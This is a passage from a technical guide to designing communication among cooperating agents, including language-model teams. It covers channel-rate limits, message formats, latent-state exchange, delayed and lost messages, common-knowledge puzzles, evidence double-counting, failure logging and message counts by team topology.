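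$$\frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^M}{2}$$

For a 256-bit string and a 1% error rate per call, combining four items at a time takes 85 calls and gives a wrong answer 41% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Combining 16 at a time takes 17 calls and gives a wrong answer about 15% of the time, provided the longer inputs don't raise the error rate per call.

### A limit that no code can beat

In a task that goes on over time, a channel that is slightly too narrow can make the team fail completely. Suppose one agent watches a pole that is about to fall over and another agent moves its base. The lean at step $t$ is $x(t)$, and it changes by the rule

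$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t) + \text{noise}$$

where $u(t)$ is the second agent's correction and $a$ is how much the lean grows in one step if nobody corrects it. The *data-rate theorem* states that if $|a|$ is above 1, no method can keep the lean within bounds with fewer than $\log_2 |a|$ bits per step on average.

*Control Capacity* (2017) illustrates why with binary numbers. If the lean is written in binary and $a = 2$, every step moves each digit up one place, so a digit that was too small to matter, and that the second agent doesn't know, becomes large enough to matter. The second agent has to learn and cancel one digit per step, or the unknown part grows without limit.

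If $a = 3$, the limit is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits per step. The range of possible leans triples at every step. A one-bit message, such as "left" or "right", halves the range, so the range still grows by half each step. An average of 1.5 bits also fails, because the range grows ninefold in two steps and three bits can only divide it by eight. Eight bits every five steps, or 1.6 per step, are just enough, because the range grows 243-fold and eight bits divide it by 256.

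If the agents must choose from the same number of messages at every step, they need a whole number above $a$, as Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved. For $a = 3$ that means four messages, or two bits. If the noise never exceeds $B$ in size and the agents divide the range equally, the largest possible lean in the long run is $B/(1 - 3/M)$ with $M$ messages:

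| Messages to choose from | Bits per step | Largest lean in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | grows by more than half at every step |
| 3 | 1.58 | grows by $B$ at every step |
| 4 | 2 | $4B$ |
| 8 | 3 | $1.6B$ |
| 16 | 4 | $1.2B$ |
| any value, sent exactly | unlimited | $B$ |

A plan based on free communication cancels the lean exactly at every step and keeps it within $B$. The free-communication value is the same whether the real channel carries one bit per step or a hundred, so it doesn't show when the channel is too slow. With one bit per step, the range of possible leans is more than 3,300 times as wide after 20 steps, and a better planner or code won't prevent this. Acting more often won't either, because stabilizing a pole whose lean triples every second takes 1.58 bits per second however short the steps are. The designer has to find a faster channel or let the agent that sees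 the pole also move it.

Above the limit, extra bits improve performance gradually. *Feedback control under data rate constraints* (Nair, Fagnani and colleagues, 2007) reviews trade-offs between the data rate and how quickly a system reaches its target or how far it strays from it in the long run.

Real noise has no fixed maximum, so a rare large shock will eventually push the lean outside the range the agents assumed. Kostina and colleagues handle this without extra messages. For systems with $a$ below 2, the first agent usually sends one bit for the direction of the lean. At agreed times, however, it uses the bit to report whether the lean is still inside the assumed range. If it isn't, the second agent stops correcting and widens the range at each step until the first agent confirms that the lean is inside it.

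### Conclusions, intentions or evidence

Most teams can send more than the minimum and must decide what to add. A conclusion is usually the shortest message, but it leaves out how strong the evidence was. Suppose the two agents with clear and foggy views report to a third agent, which must pick the site. If they send only their sites, the third agent has to guess whenever they disagree, and the team earns 8.0. If each adds one bit for "clear" or "foggy", the team earns 9.0. In the earlier example, two bits were enough because agent 2 combined the evidence before replying. Conclusions therefore work best when the sender already has all the relevant evidence, while evidence is worth the extra length when the receiver has to combine several reports.

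When agents mainly need to avoid getting in each other's way, they can exchange *intentions*. In *ToM2C* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021), cameras turn to cover as many moving targets as possible together. Each camera uses its teammates' positions and directions to estimate what they can see, then predicts which targets they will choose. It may then send a teammate its prediction of that teammate's choices, as one probability per target. Wang and colleagues report higher rewards and lower communication costs than with earlier methods, including one that sent encoded observations. The predictions are also easier for a person to read than encoded observations.

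If a camera sends its intentions rather than its evidence, its teammate can't tell from the message when the camera's prediction is wrong because it missed a target.

### When shorter messages cost more

Language models can write messages of any length, so designers have to choose what to leave out. *What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compared five kinds of message: everything the sender wrote, including its reasoning; a reply written with the model's reasoning mode off; only the conclusion; a brief summary; and only the sender's work product, such as a plan or a critique. It tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters in two layouts. In the first, two agents answered a question together after each had read five paragraphs, only one of them relevant. In the second, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked one after another.

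No kind of message was best everywhere. Sending everything used many tokens and rarely gave the best results. Sending only conclusions worked fairly well in the four-agent sequence, where each role's place in the order made clear what its output was for. It worked much worse when two agents had to combine evidence, because the receiving agent needed to know what the sender had seen and what was still missing. Sending only the work product often gave the best answers in the two-agent layout but used about three times as many tokens as the other methods. The agents took more turns, apparently because the messages no longer contained cues for when to stop.

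Huang and colleagues then designed a message with three fields: the action that the sender took or that the reader should take next, the state or evidence behind it, and the result. The sender can reason at any length, but its reasoning stays out of the shared history. The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter model performed on one set of two-agent questions. The F1 score measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

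| What the readers see | F1 score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full text history | 59.5 | 9,384 |
| Only the latest message, free-form | 68.6 | 7,281 |
| Debate between four agents over three rounds | 69.6 | 13,520 |
| Action, state and result | 69.9 | 6,704 |
| State and result | 64.9 | 6,826 |
| Action and result | 65.2 | 6,741 |
| Result only | 64.3 | 7,571 |

The messages in the last row are compressed too much. Each is shorter than a message with all three fields, but the team uses 13% more tokens and gives worse answers. A designer who measured only message length would choose this version, the worst of the four. It is better to count the tokens spent on the whole task and to lengthen messages step by step until the payoff stops rising.

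The three-field message scored at least as well as debate in this layout and used at most about half the tokens. But every method scored lower with the two larger models than with the smallest one, which suggests that the score depends on something besides how well the agents cooperate. In the four-agent sequence, the three-field message matched debate's average accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens. Debate scored about three points higher at every model size on one of the two sets of competition mathematics problems.

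Huang and colleagues also tried the method in two coding systems, using the 14-billion-parameter model on 500 real software problems. They removed earlier free-form text from the history but kept tool calls, tool results and short summaries.

| System | Solved before | Solved after | Tokens per solved problem before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 97 | 115 | 3.82 million | 3.43 million |
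| SWE-agent | 128 | 121 | 2.46 million | 1.30 million |

Both changes in the number of solved problems are small enough to be chance. The saving in SWE-agent is large and comes from halving the input. In OpenHands, tokens per solved problem fell by 10%, but total tokens, calculated from the number of solved problems, rose by about 6%. SWE-agent normally runs a single agent, so its result is about what an agent should leave for its own later turns. The model never solved much more than a quarter of the problems, and a stronger one might need different information.

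### Learning what to say

Robots and game-playing agents often have no language to write summaries in, so designers let them learn a message code during training. Each agent's network turns its observation into a list of numbers, teammates' networks take the list as input, and training adjusts all the networks to raise the team's payoff. As with learned gates, this is difficult because the payoff is a noisy training signal.

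Sending every observation doesn't guarantee that teammates can use the information. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park et al., 2026) studies a task in the video game StarCraft II where one scout sees an enemy and its teammates have to work out where it is. After two million training steps, agents that received every teammate's observation still estimated the enemy's position poorly. The paper attributes this to redundant information. An ideal agent could ignore the redundancy, but a trained network first has to learn which inputs matter.

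Bae and colleagues asked a language model to write a program that turns observations into messages. They gave it a plain-language description of the goal and of every number in the state and the observations. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the full state from one agent's observations, with and without the messages. They told the language model which parts of the state the agents couldn't recover, and it revised the program. A second revision reduced the differences between agents, and further revisions had almost no effect. During the game the agents run the program, so they don't need to call a language model at every step.

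Bae and colleagues report more accurate position estimates and better play than with earlier learned codes. A person can also read the program and see what the agents send, which is rarely possible with a learned list of numbers. But the method aims to let every agent reconstruct the whole state, and a good joint decision may need much less information. On a very narrow channel, a designer should instead test whether each item added to a message changes what the agents do.

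### Sending only what has changed

Teams of language models often work on shared documents such as plans or code. The simplest way to keep every agent up to date is to put the full documents into every prompt, even when nothing has changed. In *Token Coherence*, Parakhin (2026) borrowed a remedy from computer processors, whose cores keep local copies of shared data. When one core changes its copy, the others are notified that theirs are out of date and fetch the new version only if they need it. In Parakhin's version, when an agent finishes changing a document, the other agents receive a 12-token notice.

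Parakhin tested this in a simulation with four agents, three documents of 4,096 tokens each and 40 steps, and ran every setting ten times. At each step, each agent had a 75% chance of acting, and each action either read or changed one randomly chosen document. The simulation did not use a language model. Parakhin compared the method with resending all three documents to all four agents at every step.

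The table adds a third method, which immediately sends each changed document to the other three agents. With the same settings, a run has about 120 actions and a 5% chance of change at each action, so this method sends about six changes to three agents each, on top of the first copies.

| Chance that an action changes a document | Tokens, resending everything | Tokens, sending each change to everyone | Tokens, notice and fetch | Saving from notice and fetch, compared with resending everything |
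|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,980,000 | 123,000 | 98,000 | 95.0% |
| 10% | 1,980,000 | 197,000 | 152,000 | 92.3% |
| 25% | 1,980,000 | 418,000 | 231,000 | 88.3% |
| 50% | 1,979,000 | 786,000 | 312,000 | 84.2% |

When documents rarely change, almost all of the saving comes from not resending unchanged text, which needs no special method. Notices help more when documents change often, because a document may change several times before an agent needs it again. The agents always fetch whole documents, so sending only the changed passages could save more.

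The saving on a real bill would probably be smaller. The simulation counts a document's tokens only when an agent fetches it, although a stored copy in the agent's context adds to the cost of every later call. Parakhin argues that modern agents keep references to documents and load the text only when they need it. But in a test with agents that worked this way, the recommended method used 341,036 tokens, while a method that refreshed every agent's copy at each change used 16,798. Parakhin recommends the second method for such systems and says the most significant limitation is the lack of tests with real language models.

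### Passing internal states instead of text

Two language models that exchange text do some work twice. The sender turns its internal calculations into words one token at a time, and the reader turns the words back into internal calculations. In *latent communication*, the sender passes some of its internal calculations directly. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 works that use this method and identifies three main kinds of message.

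| What the sender passes | What it contains | What both models must share |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent input tokens | a token, or a blend of the tokens the sender considered | compatible embeddings |
| Hidden states, the output of one layer of the network | the sender's partly processed understanding of its text | a similar design, or a trained translation between the two |
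| The key-value cache, stored results for every token at every layer | what the sender has read, in a form from which the reader can continue | the same or a compatible design, or a trained translation |

Liu points out that a token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, because a model chooses it from a fixed vocabulary, while a single hidden state has room for more than 40,000 bits. A hidden state may therefore preserve the sender's uncertainty and the alternatives it rejected, which are lost when it chooses a token. But this comparison favors hidden states, because a text message has many tokens and the reader may not be able to use all of a hidden state's capacity.

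The extra information also has to travel over the channel. Consider a model with 32 layers, each of which stores 4,096 numbers for a token's key and another 4,096 for its value, at 16 bits per number. Its cache takes about half a megabyte per token. A 1,000-token message is a few kilobytes as text and about 500 megabytes as a cache, which would take some 44 minutes to send over the car radios measured earlier. Many models store less than this, but their caches are still far larger than the text. Latent communication can save computing time between models in one data centre, but text is much faster to send over a low-bandwidth channel.

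Liu recommends it when the models work closely together, can share internal states, need to respond quickly, and exchange intermediate results that no user has to see. The reported savings don't show which method is best, because the studies used different models, hardware and comparisons.

When agents exchange internal states instead of text, people lose a readable record of the work. A person can find the point in a log of written messages where one agent misread a number and the next one relied on it, but needs special tools to trace the same error through a log of internal states. Liu names debugging, safety review and work between organisations as reasons to keep text, and describes a compromise in which agents pass internal states among themselves but write their final answers and justifications in words. The designer could also have the sender write out each message for the log, but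 that brings back the writing time that the method was meant to save, and the written version might differ from what the receiving agent took from the internal states.

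## Plan for messages that arrive late or not at all

Even a well-chosen message is less useful if it arrives late, and losing it may do harm if the receiving agent draws the wrong conclusion from the silence.

### Planning with old observations

In a *delayed-sharing* model, every observation reaches the other agents exactly $k$ steps late. At step $t$, all agents know everything the team observed up to step $t-k$, and each agent also knows its own last $k$ observations.

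With a delay of one step, each agent has to remember only its own newest observation and the belief that follows from the shared observations. Al-Husseini and colleagues note that an agent can work out its teammates' latest actions from the team's joint policy, because the observations behind those actions have now arrived.

With a delay of two steps, this no longer works. In the tiger problem, an agent can't be sure whether its teammate opened a door in the last step, which would have put the tiger behind a random door again. To calculate how likely each of the teammate's possible actions was, it has to remember its own last two observations and the rule its teammate was following. With a delay of $k$ steps, an agent needs the shared belief, its own last $k$ observations and the rules the whole team used while those observations were still private.

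Delay also makes planning harder. For each shared belief, the planner has to choose a rule for every agent that gives an action for each set of private observations the agent might hold. In the tiger problem, the planner chooses among nine joint actions when there is no delay, 81 pairs of rules with a one-step delay, 6,561 with two steps, and about 43 million with three.

Oliehoek and colleagues proved that longer delays never raise the team's best value. If the delay is as long as the run, no observation reaches a teammate before the last decision, so the team gets the no-communication value. How fast the value falls as the delay grows depends on how quickly the world changes and how much the team loses by waiting.

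### Waiting or acting on old news

In the meeting example, the agents earn 8.0 if agent 1's report arrives before they set off and 6.4 if each follows its own observation. Suppose the payoff shrinks by 5% for every step they wait. If the report takes $k$ steps, waiting for it earns

$$8.0 \times 0.95^k$$

This is 6.52 for four steps and 6.19 for five, so the agents should wait up to four steps. If each observation were right 90% of the time, they should wait only two steps, because they would do nearly as well without the report.

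If an older report has already arrived, the agents can act on it instead of waiting for a newer one. Suppose that waiting has no penalty but the right site switches to the other place with probability 0.05 at each step. Agent 1 looks once and sends a report, which takes $k$ steps to arrive. Both agents then look again and set off. The report is still right with probability $0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.9^k$, and if both agents follow it, they end up at the same place even when it is wrong.

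| Delay in steps | Site fixed, payoff shrinks 5% per step, agents wait for the report | Site may move, agents follow the old report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 7.60 | 7.70 |
| 2 | 7.22 | 7.43 |
| 3 | 6.86 | 7.19 |
| 4 | 6.52 | 6.97 |
| 5 | 6.19 | 6.77 |
| 7 | 5.59 | 6.43 |
| 8 | 5.31 | 6.29 |

The two agents do better acting on a report up to seven steps old than on their own fresh observations, which they can't share. A seven-step-old report is right only 64% of the time, compared with 80% for each agent's own observation, but relying on their own observations often sends the agents to different sites. Once the report is eight or more steps old, the agents should ignore it, and the value stays at 6.4, the same as without communication.

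When both effects are present, the agents should compare the value of the report they have with the value of the one they could wait for. Suppose they hold a report that is three steps old, worth 7.19, and a newer one will arrive in two steps. The newer report will be two steps old when it arrives, and waiting for it reduces the payoff by almost 10%, so it is worth 7.43 × 0.9025 = 6.71. This is less than 7.19, so they should set off now.

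The slow diplomatic messages of the Cuban Missile Crisis are a human example of information going out of date before it arrives. The American and Soviet governments were hardly a team, but both wanted to avoid a nuclear war. A second, tougher Soviet message reached Washington before the Americans had answered the first, and they had to decide which to answer. The hotline that opened in 1963 made replies less likely to be out of date when they arrived.

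### When a message gets lost

Now suppose the right site is fixed, messages arrive at once or never, and each is lost with probability $p$. If agent 1 always reports what it saw, agent 2 expects a message and notices when none comes. It then follows its own observation. Agent 1 goes to the site it saw in either case, so it doesn't need to know whether its message arrived. The team earns 8.0 when the message arrives and 6.4 when it doesn't:

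$$8.0(1-p) + 6.4p = 8 - 1.6p$$

The half-price agreement, in which agent 1 speaks only if it sees B and silence means A, is more fragile. If agent 1 sees B and its message gets lost, agent 2 goes to A, agent 1 goes to B, and they earn nothing. Agent 1 sees B half the time, so the team earns

$$0.5 \times 8.0 + 0.5 \times 8.0(1-p) = 8 - 4p$$

If losses are common, agent 2 can limit the damage by ignoring silence and following its own observation. The team then earns $7.2 - 0.8p$, compared with $8 - 4p$ if agent 2 treats silence as information. Ignoring silence is better only when $p$ exceeds 0.25.

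If each message costs $c$, reporting every time earns $8 - 1.6p - c$, and the agreement earns $8 - 4p - c/2$. The agreement is therefore better only when $c$ exceeds $4.8p$. If $c$ also exceeds $3.2 - 8p$, the team earns more by sending nothing.

| Chance of loss | Report every time if $c$ is | Let silence mean A if $c$ is | Send nothing if $c$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | below 3.2 | above 3.2 |
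| 0.05 | below 0.24 | 0.24 to 2.8 | above 2.8 |
| 0.1 | below 0.48 | 0.48 to 2.4 | above 2.4 |
| 0.2 | below 0.96 | 0.96 to 1.6 | above 1.6 |
| 0.25 | below 1.2 | never | above 1.2 |

The radios in the earlier car tests lost 38% of their packets even when the channel had enough capacity for the data. On such a channel, agents can't use silence as a message unless they repeat the messages they do send.

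Agent 1 could also send two copies of its message when it sees B and nothing when it sees A. This averages one message per meeting, the same as reporting every time. If losses are independent, both copies fail with probability $p^2$, and the team earns $8 - 4p^2 - c$. At 10% loss this is 7.96 before the communication cost, compared with 7.84 for one report every time. But if the channel tends to fail for seconds at a time, both copies may be lost together. In the worst case the second copy adds nothing, and the team earns 7.6 before the communication cost.

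An agent often can't tell a lost message from a late one. Suppose 10% of messages get lost, each of the others has a 50% chance of arriving at each step, and the payoff again shrinks by 5% per step. Agent 2 should wait another step only if the message has more than a 21% chance of arriving in that step. That chance starts at 45% and falls with every empty step, because the message is increasingly likely to be lost. After four empty steps it is 18%, so agent 2 should stop waiting and follow its own observation. A timeout calculated this way is better than a round number because it accounts for the payoff lost by waiting and how well the agent can do alone.

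### Two generals who need to be certain

A famous argument in distributed computing appears to rule out reliable teamwork over a channel that can lose messages. The computer scientist Jim Gray formulated it in 1978 as the *coordinated attack problem*. Two divisions of an army are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses the problem in terms of what the generals know.

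General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and the messenger arrives. A doesn't know this, so B sends him back with an acknowledgement. But B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement has arrived, so A has to acknowledge that, and so on. Suppose some plan did work, and take the one that uses the fewest deliveries. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must then attack even if it didn't, because the plan guarantees that they attack together. The plan would therefore work without the last message, so it didn't use the fewest deliveries. The only plan left is one without messages, and the generals have no reason to attack without any.

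Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, such as "A knows that B knows about the attack". A guaranteed joint attack requires *common knowledge*, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses proved that no exchange of messages can create common knowledge when delivery isn't guaranteed. Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, states the same result for channels that may delay a message for any length of time.

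Does this defeat a team? Halpern notes that the generals have identical interests, as the members of a team do. But the problem asks for a guarantee, and it specifies neither payoffs nor the chance that a messenger gets through. Suppose the team earns 10 if both attack, 0 if neither does, and −20 if only one does. General A sends $m$ messengers at once and attacks, and B attacks if at least one arrives. If the enemy captures each messenger independently with probability $p$, the team earns

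$$10(1-p^m) - 20p^m = 10 - 30p^m$$

At $p = 0.3$, the expected payoff is 1.0 with one messenger, 9.2 with three and 9.9 with five. If each messenger costs 0.1, five is the best number, and the team earns 9.4. Even if a lone attack cost a million, 15 messengers would bring the expected payoff within 0.02 of the ideal. The generals still lack common knowledge, but they can do almost as well without it. The impossibility result applies only if they treat any risk of a lone attack as unacceptable.

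The calculation assumes that $p$ is known and that each messenger gets through or fails independently of the others. Halpern defends leaving probabilities out of the problem because they are often very hard to estimate, for example when messages fail because of congestion. If there is a 5% chance that the enemy captures every messenger that night, the expected payoff cannot exceed 8.5, however many are sent. In that case, adding a second kind of channel helps more than sending extra copies on the first.

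A cautious team can also plan for the worst pattern of losses. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) examines a method by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch that does this with a random number. The generals exchange everything they know for $R$ rounds, and one of them secretly draws a number from 1 to $R$ and includes it in its messages. Each general counts the levels of knowledge it has reached. At the end, a general attacks if it knows the number and its count is at least as large.

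The two counts never differ by more than one, so the generals disagree only if the number equals the higher count. An opponent that decides which messages to block without seeing the number can make this happen with a probability of at most $1/R$. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can guarantee a lower probability under these conditions. This is because the chance of an attack must rise from 0 to 1 over a series of cases that runs from "no message arrives" to "every message arrives", and it can rise only in $R$ steps, each no larger than the chance of disagreement. With 100 rounds, the expected loss from lone attacks is at most 20/100 = 0.2.

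### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein found a breakdown that probabilities and payoffs don't prevent. In Rubinstein (1989), *The Electronic Mail Game*, two players have to choose between two plans. Conditions are usually normal, and then each player earns 10 if both follow the usual plan. In rare conditions, each earns 10 if both follow a special plan, and nothing if both follow the usual one. A player who follows the special plan alone always loses 20, while the other gets nothing. (The numbers are chosen here for illustration.)

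Only player 1 sees which conditions hold. If they are rare, player 1's computer sends a message, and the two computers automatically acknowledge each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so on average about a hundred get through. Both players then know that conditions are rare, know that the other knows, and so on for many levels. Yet if player 1 follows the usual plan in normal conditions, rational players never follow the special plan, however many messages have arrived.

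If player 2 receives nothing, conditions are probably normal, so player 2 follows the usual plan. If player 1 has sent a message and received no reply, either the message or the reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost (50.25%), because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. The special plan would then give player 1 an average payoff of about −5, even if player 2 followed it whenever the message arrived. The usual plan can't give less than 0, so player 1 follows it. The same reasoning applies to player 2 after sending one reply and hearing nothing more, and so on for each later message.

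The result is fairly robust. According to *Faulty Communication*, an article on variations of the game, it still holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

In a team, by contrast, both players bear the loss of 20. Suppose they agree that player 1 will follow the special plan whenever conditions are rare and player 2 will follow it after receiving at least one message. If player 1 hears no reply, keeping to the agreement still earns about −5 on average, but switching to the usual plan now earns about −10, because half the time player 2 follows the special plan alone. So player 1 keeps to the agreement. In rare conditions the team earns 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, close to the ideal of 10.

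If both players always follow the usual plan, neither can do better by changing alone, even though they share a payoff. A team that plans together can choose the better agreement, but agents that learn by trial and error may get stuck in the worse one, as in the earlier example of learned gates.

The automatic replies also contribute to the breakdown, because a missing reply gives player 1 a reason to doubt that the message arrived. If player 2's computer can't reply, player 1 believes with probability 0.99 that the message arrived and expects to earn 9.7 by following the special plan, so even selfish players can coordinate. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* describes another version in which players can coordinate if messages rarely fail, because a mediator informs both players in the same way.

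### How sure the agents need to be

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines a useful condition between "both have heard" and common knowledge. A fact is *common $p$-belief* if every agent thinks it at least $p$ likely, thinks it at least $p$ likely that all of them do, and so on without end. We write the threshold as $q$ because $p$ already stands for the chance of loss here.

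Instead of checking an endless list of beliefs, it is enough to find an event that every agent believes with probability at least $q$ whenever it happens. For the generals, one such event is "at least one messenger reached B". When it happens, B is certain of it, and A believes it with probability $1 - p^m$. With five messengers and $p = 0.3$, the delivery is common 0.998-belief. In the electronic mail game, however, when no reply comes, player 1 assigns a probability of only 0.4975 to the message having arrived. More messages don't help, because the sender of the last one always has the same doubt.

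The payoffs determine how large $q$ has to be. Let $G$ be the gain from acting together and $L$ the loss when one agent acts alone. If each player bears its own loss, acting is worthwhile only if the other will act with a probability of at least

$$\frac{L}{G+L} = \frac{20}{30} \approx 0.67$$

If the loss is shared, holding back while the other acts also costs $L$, and the threshold falls to

$$\frac{L}{G+2L} = \frac{20}{50} = 0.4$$

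The doubt in the electronic mail game is too great for the first threshold but not for the second. The second threshold is always below 0.5, however large the loss. A team's designer therefore has to judge whether the chance of delivery is high enough for the stakes. The agents don't need messages to agree on the rule, because the designer can build it into all of them before they start. Halpern and Moses compare such information to the meaning of a red traffic light, which is common knowledge among licensed drivers.

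### An experiment with loss and delay

All these calculations assume that agents interpret messages correctly. Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested simpler agents in a simulated search. Four agents started at the corners of a 50-by-50 grid and had 200 steps to find a hidden target. Each could see two cells in every direction and could cover at most 40% of the grid alone. The agents each kept a probability for every cell and always moved towards the most likely one.

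Farr and colleagues compared four protocols. In the first, agents sent nothing. In the second, they sent their best guess and a measure of how uncertain they were at every step. In the third, they sent the five cells they considered most likely, with probabilities, at every step. In the fourth, they sent the same content as in the third, but only when their uncertainty had changed by a set amount since their last message.

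One study tested each protocol with base loss rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, delays of 0, 1 and 3 steps, and a requirement that two, three or four agents reach the target. It ran each of the 108 resulting conditions 1,000 times. Actual loss exceeds the base rate when agents send at the same moment, because their messages interfere with each other. At a base rate of 0.3, a lone sender loses 30% of its messages, but four simultaneous senders lose 76%.

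The table shows the results when three agents had to reach the target. The last two columns are for the perfect channel.

| What the agents sent | Success, perfect channel | Success, base loss 0.3 and delay 3 | Failed runs in which the agents' beliefs nearly matched | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 12% | 0% | 0 |
| Best guess, every step | 34% | 38% | 100% | 1,943 |
| Five likeliest cells, every step | 63% | 62% | 100% | 1,608 |
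| Five likeliest cells, after a change | 70% | 69% | 10% | 24 |

Loss and delay made almost no difference. The changes between the two success columns are small enough to be chance. Even silent teams, which the channel can't affect, had success rates that varied between 37% and 41% across conditions when two agents had to reach the target.

The design helps explain this. Agents that send at every step repeat themselves so often that many messages get through. The target never moves, so a report three steps old is as accurate as a new one, and a three-step delay is short in a run of 200 steps. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks where information goes out of date.

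Its more important finding is that when agents sent messages at every step over a perfect channel, they came to hold nearly the same beliefs in every run that failed. Farr and colleagues call this combination of agreement and failure *malignant epistemic herding*. The cause is double counting. Each agent treats a teammate's repeated message as fresh evidence, becomes more confident, and reports its higher confidence back.

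In the meeting example, one report from an agent that is right 80% of the time gives odds of 4 to 1. If the reader counts three copies of that report as independent, the odds become 64 to 1, and the reader is 98% sure instead of 80%. In the search, the mistake also makes the agents head for the same wrong cell and leave the rest of the grid unexplored. An observer who measured only agreement between the agents would think they were doing well.

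For teams that sent their best guess, the share of failed runs with matching beliefs fell from 100% to 84% at the highest message loss and delay, but their success rate didn't clearly improve. Sending only after a change worked much better, nearly eliminating the herding with about 1% of the messages. On a 100 by 100 grid, it succeeded in 58% of runs, compared with 45% for sending the same content at every step.

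Farr and colleagues chose the threshold for sending that produced the least herding. In the test with three agents required, teams using it succeeded in 69.5% of runs. A higher threshold gave 75.5%, although about twice as large a share of the failures involved herding. A designer who cares about finding the target should choose the higher threshold. Farr and colleagues also write that all three kinds of message improved success over silence, but when only two agents had to arrive, teams that sent their best guess succeeded in 39% of runs and silent teams in 40%.

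### What to build in, and what to look for in the logs

*Repetition* suits short messages and tight deadlines, because the sender doesn't have to wait for an answer. If losses come in bursts, the sender should space the copies out. Each message needs a number so that the receiver can recognise copies and count the message only once.

*Acknowledgements* suit long messages. Suppose a message has 1,000 bytes, an acknowledgement has 10, and 10% of each get lost. Always sending two copies uses 2,000 bytes. Sending the second copy only when no acknowledgement comes uses about 1,200 on average and is just as reliable. But the sender has to wait for the reply, which took about 4 seconds on the underwater link described earlier. If the acknowledgement is as long as the message, as with one-bit reports, always sending two copies uses less data and is faster. An acknowledgement is useful only if the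 sender can still do something about a missing one, such as resending the message. Acknowledging acknowledgements adds traffic and still leaves doubt about whether the last one arrived.

*Time stamps* let an agent see how old a message is. In the version of the meeting example where the site can move, the agents can agree to ignore any report more than seven steps old. Both can apply this rule if they know the meeting time, because agent 1 knows when it sent the report and agent 2 can read the time stamp. Without a time stamp, they might follow a report that is 12 steps old and earn 5.8, less than the 6.4 they would earn without messages.

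A *fallback policy* tells each agent what to do when an expected message doesn't come. The designer has to plan it for the whole team, because the sender usually won't know that the reader has switched to it. Agent 2's fallback works in the meeting example because agent 1 does the same thing whether or not its message arrives. If agents can act to regain contact, as in the semi-decentralized model, the fallback can include those actions. The fallback needs a deadline so that two agents don't wait for each other indefinitely.

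To find out which failure occurred, the designer usually has to compare the sender's log with the reader's. Each log should record message numbers, sending and arrival times, and which messages the agent had when it acted. Message numbers are especially useful because, unlike times, they can be compared without synchronised clocks.

| Failure | What the logs show | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Message arrives too late | Its arrival time is after the decision it was meant to inform | Shorter messages, earlier sending, or a plan that doesn't need it |
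| Messages are queuing | The age of messages on arrival keeps rising | Send less or less often |
| Reader treats old news as fresh | It acts on a message older than the agreed limit | Check time stamps before use |
| Message gets lost | A sending entry has no matching arrival, or the reader's numbers skip one | Repetition or acknowledgements |
| Reader misinterprets silence | The sender records a message, and the reader takes the action that silence stands for | Send at agreed times even when there is no news |
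| Acknowledgement gets lost | The reader records the same message number twice | Ignore duplicates |
| Agents count evidence twice | Their confidence rises when none of them has observed anything new | Send only new evidence, with its origin |
| Agents wait for each other | Both record waiting, and neither records sending | A deadline and a fallback policy |

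## Choose how many agents to use and who talks to whom

Each added agent gives a team another observation or another worker, but also more messages for the other agents to read. How fast this reading grows with the number of agents depends on who messages whom, and models with free communication leave the reading out entirely.

### Count messages and readings

Suppose $n$ agents each have a report of the same length, and the team needs to combine the reports. In a *chain*, each agent reads the message from the agent before it, adds its own part and passes the result on. In a *star*, one agent acts as coordinator: the others send it their reports, and it sends the combined result back to each of them. In an *all-to-all* exchange, every agent sends its report to every other agent.

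| Topology | Readings per round | 5 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Most readings by one agent | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | $n-1$ | 4 | 9 | 99 | 1 | $n-1$ |
| Star | $2(n-1)$ | 8 | 18 | 198 | $n-1$ | 2 |
| All-to-all | $n(n-1)$ | 20 | 90 | 9,900 | $n-1$ | 1 |

The number of readings grows linearly with the number of agents in the chain and the star, but quadratically in the all-to-all exchange. Going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies it by 11 in the first two and by 110 in the third. The chain needs the fewest readings but is the slowest, and only its last agent knows the combined result. Passing the result back to the others doubles the chain's readings.

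If agents send a separate message to each reader, the number of messages equals the number of readings. On a broadcast channel, one message reaches everyone, so an all-to-all exchange among $n$ agents takes only $n$ messages, though still $n(n-1)$ readings. The number of messages therefore matters mainly for robots that share a radio channel, while the number of readings matters for language models, because they process every token they receive.

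The linear counts apply only if a combined message is no longer than a single report. If the coordinator forwards every report in full, the team reads as much as in an all-to-all exchange. If each agent in a chain appends its report to the earlier ones, ten agents read 45 reports' worth of text instead of 9. A star saves reading only if the coordinator condenses the reports, and the other agents don't see what it leaves out.

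### How many agents should speak

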